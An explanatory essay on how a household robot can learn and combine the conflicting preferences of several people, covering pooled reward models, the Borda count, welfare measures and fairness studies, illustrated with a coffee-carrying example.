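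The robot shouldn't shorten a common message by stating only the fact most people are missing. If it announces only that the mug is full, Dina will understand the detour but Emil and Ana won't. They may even find the detour odder than before, because coffee in a full mug is more likely to spill on a long trip.

Kolb and colleagues tested a way for a robot to choose what to tell one person. The robot listed the objects whose locations she probably had wrong, and a language model picked those relevant to what she was about to do. When the model was given the whole list at once, 56 per cent of the objects it picked were relevant, and it found 86 per cent of the relevant ones. When it was given each object separately, 77 per cent of its picks were relevant, but it found 41 per cent of the relevant ones. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to dislike irrelevant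 warnings. This seems right for finding ingredients, and irrelevant messages to a whole household would annoy more people. But a robot carrying coffee would do better with the first method, because failing to mention a laptop is worse than giving several unnecessary warnings.

An explanation also changes what people's later answers mean. Once Emil knows about the laptop, he will choose path B with probability 0.73 even if he is still standing behind the fridge door. The robot therefore has to record what it has told him as well as what he can see. If it asked the two guests before saying anything, it would probably conclude that they disagreed and look for a compromise. After one sentence about the laptop, both would probably ask for the long path.

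## When one action must serve several people

Dina and Emil disagreed only because one of them couldn't see the laptop. Other disagreements remain even when everyone knows the same facts. Ana wants the mug kept away from her laptop and Ben wants it kept away from people, but a path that takes the mug farther from the laptop may bring it closer to someone.

If the robot brings each person a coffee in turn, it can satisfy different preferences by carrying Ana's mug her way and Ben's mug his way, provided it knows whom it is serving. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) tests a simple version of this with requests such as "find Lily's backpack", where the robot has to work out which object belongs to whom. But when the robot brings one pot to the whole household at the table, it can take only one path, and everyone has to accept it.

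An errand for one person can affect others. In *COMMET* (2025), a home robot may find that someone else is occupying the space it needs. A language model then looks at five earlier cases and picks the response the robot's user would prefer. This may suit a robot with one owner, but in a shared kitchen somebody still has to decide whose preferences come first.

### Two votes to one

Suppose two paths, X and Y, have the same length and tilt. Path X stays slightly farther from the laptop than path Y does, but it passes right beside the people at the table. The household values the paths as follows.

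| | Path X | Path Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 5 |
| Chloe | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 20 |
| Worst-off person | 0 | 5 |
| Product | 0 | 250 |

If people answer without noise, Ana and Chloe always choose X and Ben always chooses Y. A pooled reward model receives two answers for X for every answer for Y, so it gives X a reward about 0.69 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. Repeating the query a thousand times won't change this, because Ben's answer counts the same whether he prefers Y by 10 points or by 1.

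The last three rows show common ways of combining people's values. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (2025) uses the term "utilitarian welfare" for the total and "egalitarian welfare" for the value for the least happy person. The product, known as Nash welfare, favours high values but penalises inequality. Y scores highest on all three. Kim and colleagues used similar measures to evaluate PREC, but each of their simulated users had an assigned policy, so no single action had to serve everyone.

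*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss from a method like pooling as the best possible average value divided by the average the method achieves. Here the ratio is 20 divided by 12, or 1.67. If Ben valued Y at 100, it would be about 9, although nobody's answers would change.

Noise in the answers can help, because people make fewer mistakes when they care more. If everyone follows the Bradley–Terry formula, Ana and Chloe pick X 73 per cent of the time and Ben almost never does. X then gets only 49 per cent of the answers, and the pooled model narrowly favours Y. *Distortion of AI Alignment* accordingly gives much less pessimistic limits on the loss when answers are noisy. But if all three answered more consistently, as if their values were twice as large, X would get 59 per cent and the pooled model would favour X. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali,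 Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which changing only the amount of noise reverses the pooled ranking of two options.

### What a pooled reward model ranks by

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. When engineers pool answers, each person's identity becomes hidden context, and so does what that person could see, as with Emil behind the fridge door. In the paper's main example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This helps the majority a little but harms poorer students a great deal.

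They prove that a pooled model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

$A$ is the set of options, and $P$ is the probability that an answer from the pool favours $a$ over $b$, with an option counting as half a win against itself. The Borda count is therefore an option's average share of wins. The proof assumes a finite set of options, unlimited answers, queries that draw every pair equally often, and a model that can give each option any score. A robot that computes rewards from a few features is more limited in the scores it can give, so its ranking may differ.

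The result follows from how the Bradley–Terry formula fits data. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps scores finite and doesn't change their order. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so the options that win most often have the highest scores.

With two options, this is a majority vote. More options can produce odder results, for example when the robot's queries also include paths V and Z.

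| Path | Value to Ana and to Chloe | Value to Ben | Total | Average share of wins against the other paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Y | 5 | 10 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Z | 4 | 6 | 14 | 0.33 |
| V | 3 | 8 | 14 | 0.22 |

The pooled model now ranks Y first because everyone prefers Y to both Z and V, which raises Y's share of wins. Nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, and nobody would choose Z or V. Ben is better off only because of which paths the designer happened to include. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, a third option makes up 2 per cent of the alternatives in the data. Raising its share to 4 per cent reverses the pooled ranking of the other two, even with unlimited answers.

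If Ben cared much less, his values might keep their order but all lie between 5 and 6. Path X would then have the highest total, 17 compared with 16 for Y, and a majority would prefer it to every other path. But everyone's noise-free answers would stay the same, so the pooled model would still rank Y first. No method can determine from these answers which path has the higher total, because they fit both versions of Ben. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons with hidden context can't always reveal the average reward, and Shirali and colleagues extend this to noisy, anonymous answers. The Borda count averages wins, not rewards, although Poddar and colleagues describe standard methods as averaging over people's differences.

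The two averages give the same ranking when each person's departure from the group's average is random, independent from path to path, and equally spread for every path. Small differences in taste may roughly meet these conditions, but the disagreement over a path that two people like and a third can't stand does not.

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If Ana and Chloe pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's share of wins would fall to 0.56 and X would come first. Separate reward models don't remove this incentive, because people can still gain by exaggerating their preferences when the robot adds up their rewards.

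### Finding disagreement without recording names

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model learns a range of possible scores for each option. In one version, each option has an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread pulls the probability towards a half. Path X wins two-thirds of its comparisons with each of the other paths, although they differ greatly in quality. A large spread for X would explain this. The robot could then compare paths by a pessimistic score, such as the one an option falls below only 1 per cent of the time, and avoid X.

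The method also estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the options and how much from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on raters' judgments of chatbot responses. The options accounted for 89 per cent of the variation when raters judged only helpfulness, and 77 per cent when they judged only harmlessness. When the researchers mixed the two sets of judgments without labelling them, the figure fell to 53 per cent.

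With only X and Y to compare, though, the robot couldn't determine which path was divisive, because many combinations of averages and spreads fit a two-to-one split. The formula also treats scores for different paths as independent, even though the person who dislikes X likes Y. Since the robot can't identify who is unhappy, it can't ask Ben about it.

A little information about who answered can help. Shirali and colleagues show how to partially correct a pooled method when each answer is paired with another from the same person, who can remain anonymous. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that two-way comparisons are part of the problem and that three-way comparisons are necessary. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups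 as separate objectives and looks for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. In the kitchen, this would rule out Z and V, since everyone prefers Y to them, but it wouldn't decide between X and Y.

### Whether people's rewards can be added up

Preferring Y because its total is 20 assumes that a point means the same to Ben as it does to Ana. Noise-free answers don't support this assumption, because they show only the order in which each person ranks the paths. Someone could therefore reasonably defend pooling, since it counts wins and doesn't rely on totals that may be meaningless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

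The noise in people's answers provides a rough unit. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of one point means that someone picks the option they value more 73 per cent of the time. But this treats consistency as a measure of how much people care. If distraction made Ben's answers so inconsistent that his estimated values shrank to a sixth of their proper size, X would have the higher total, even though Ben cared just as much as before.

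The egalitarian and product measures also depend on where each person's zero is. Adding 10 to both of Ben's values changes none of his answers and leaves the totals 8 points apart. But the lowest value for X is now 6 and the lowest for Y is 5, so the egalitarian choice switches to X. Adding 100 instead of 10 would give X the higher product too. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum gives a ranking that doesn't depend on arbitrary choices like these. To use the other measures, a designer needs a way to set the zero, such as giving everyone's worst possible path a value of 0.

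One way to try to make the units comparable is to give everyone's best path a value of 1 as well. If X and Y are the only paths, X then scores 2 in total and Y scores 1, which again gives the same result as a majority vote. With more paths to set the scale, the result could be different.

There is no neutral way to compare people, and pooling their answers doesn't avoid the problem. Pooling weights each answer equally, so people who answer more often count for more. If Ben answered three times as many queries as either Ana or Chloe, he would outvote the two of them together. A robot that records who gave each answer can instead give each person one vote. *Aggregating User Preferences while Ensuring Equity, Diversity, and Inclusion using Graph Summarization* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule for combining preferences can satisfy a small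 set of reasonable fairness criteria at once. Designers have to choose which criteria to keep, and with a pooled model they may do so without realising it.

Privacy is a better argument for pooling. A list of Ben's reward weights could reveal that he is afraid of being burned or has trouble moving out of the way, and a pooled model doesn't store such a list. This protects people more in a large population than in a household of three, where Ana and Chloe can easily guess who objected to path X. Shirali and colleagues also point out that individual reward models need more computation to train and more storage, though the extra storage can be as little as four numbers per person if the models share features.

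### Shared features with separate rewards

None of this is an argument against sharing features. Let the shared representation consist of laptop clearance and distance from people. Path X scores 6 and 0 on these features, and path Y scores 5 and 10. Ana and Chloe give clearance a reward weight of 1 and distance from people a weight of 0, and Ben does the reverse. This reproduces every value in the first table from a single representation. The robot can then choose a path by an explicit rule:

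$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; W\big(w_1^\top\phi(\xi),\, \dots,\, w_N^\top\phi(\xi)\big)$$

$W$ is the rule for combining people's rewards, such as their total or their minimum. The household can change it without reteaching the robot. A pooled model with the same features would have only one set of weights. It would choose X even if the answers were noise-free, so the harm to Ben comes from merging the weights.

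Sharing features can still harm him if the shared set leaves out distance from people. The robot could then explain his choice of Y only by giving clearance a negative weight, as if he wanted coffee near laptops. Even a fair rule would then protect a preference he doesn't have.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes software with a similar structure. One model drafts statements for a group, another predicts how each participant would rank them, and an explicit rule picks the winner. People can inspect and change the rule, but changing it doesn't fully correct for biased predictions.

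Keeping people's rewards separate doesn't guarantee that a minority will do well. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers two groups that make up 99 and 1 per cent of a population and want completely different things. Maximising total welfare serves the larger group and hurts the smaller one. The paper therefore also studies a requirement that every group gain something from the algorithm. Meeting this requirement usually lowers total welfare.

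When a decision comes up repeatedly, the robot can also alternate whose preferences it follows. Suppose it vacuums once a day, at a time that disturbs either Ben or both Ana and Chloe. If it always picks the time with the fewest objections, it disturbs Ben six times in six days. If it instead minimises the number of disturbances for the person who has the most, it alternates between the two times and disturbs each person three times. This raises the total number of disturbances from six to nine, but many households would consider it fairer. *Not in My Backyard!* similarly argues that in repeated public decisions, choosing the least unpopular option each time can be unfair over the whole period. The robot can alternate only if it remembers whom it has already disturbed.

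### Robots that choose for a group

Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a case in which a robot assesses how frail an older person is and has to choose between repeating a physical test, as one person wants, and stopping, as another wants. The robot treats people's reasons and its own observations as arguments for or against each option. Every argument has a base score $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and its final strength is

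$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} \tau + (1-\tau)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0 \\[2ex] \tau - \tau\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $E$ is the total strength of the arguments that support it minus the total strength of those that attack it.

In an invented example, a robot must choose between repeating a test and stopping, and both options start with a score of 0.5. The caregiver's reason for repeating the test has a strength of 0.6. The older person's reason for stopping, that she doesn't feel safe, has a strength of 0.5. Each reason supports one option and attacks the other, so repeating the test scores 0.505 and stopping scores 0.495. If the robot also notices a risk of falling, with a strength of 0.7, stopping leads by 0.63 to 0.37. Anyone can see which argument changed the decision, and the robot doesn't need retraining.

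Somebody has to set the base scores, and they face the same difficulty of comparing people. Strengths also add up, so a person who gives three reasons has an advantage over someone who gives one equally good reason. Civit and colleagues analyse how the outcome changes with the base scores, but their case is only an illustration, so it doesn't show whether patients and caregivers would accept the robot's decisions.

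Language models could weigh such conflicts without explicit scores, but Civit and colleagues warn that they may make things up or reflect biases in their training, and that people couldn't see how the models reached a decision. In the household scenes of *RobotValues* (2026), each action the robot can take has a concrete benefit and drawback, and a language model predicts who would support or oppose it. Such predictions can't show how a real family would react. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests software agents on conflicting instructions from simulated users. The correct response depends on each user's role and authority, but families seldom have such clear ranks.

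Even a robot that applies a fairness rule correctly may not seem fair to the people it serves. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, had a simulated robot divide cookie-decorating tasks between two teammates in a virtual bakery. Their first rule tried to balance the teammates' skill at their assigned tasks and their liking for those tasks. The researchers' simulations predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7, but six participants gave the robot 3.33 on average, compared with 2.67 for a robot that only maximised output. The most skilled participants apparently wanted more of the work they were good at, but the rule gave them less.

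Chang and colleagues then designed a rule that gave efficiency a weight of 70 per cent and equity a weight of 30 per cent. Equity here compares how much each person likes her assigned tasks relative to her skill. In a second study, seven new participants rated the robot using this rule 5.14 for taking preferences into account, compared with 3.71 for the efficient robot. Ratings for overall fairness were almost the same, at 5.00 and 4.86, and teams decorated fewer cookies with the new rule, 14.45 compared with 16.30. The researchers didn't run statistical tests because there were so few participants. Each participant worked with a less skilled teammate, which was a program they believed to be a person, so nobody who was less skilled rated the rule.
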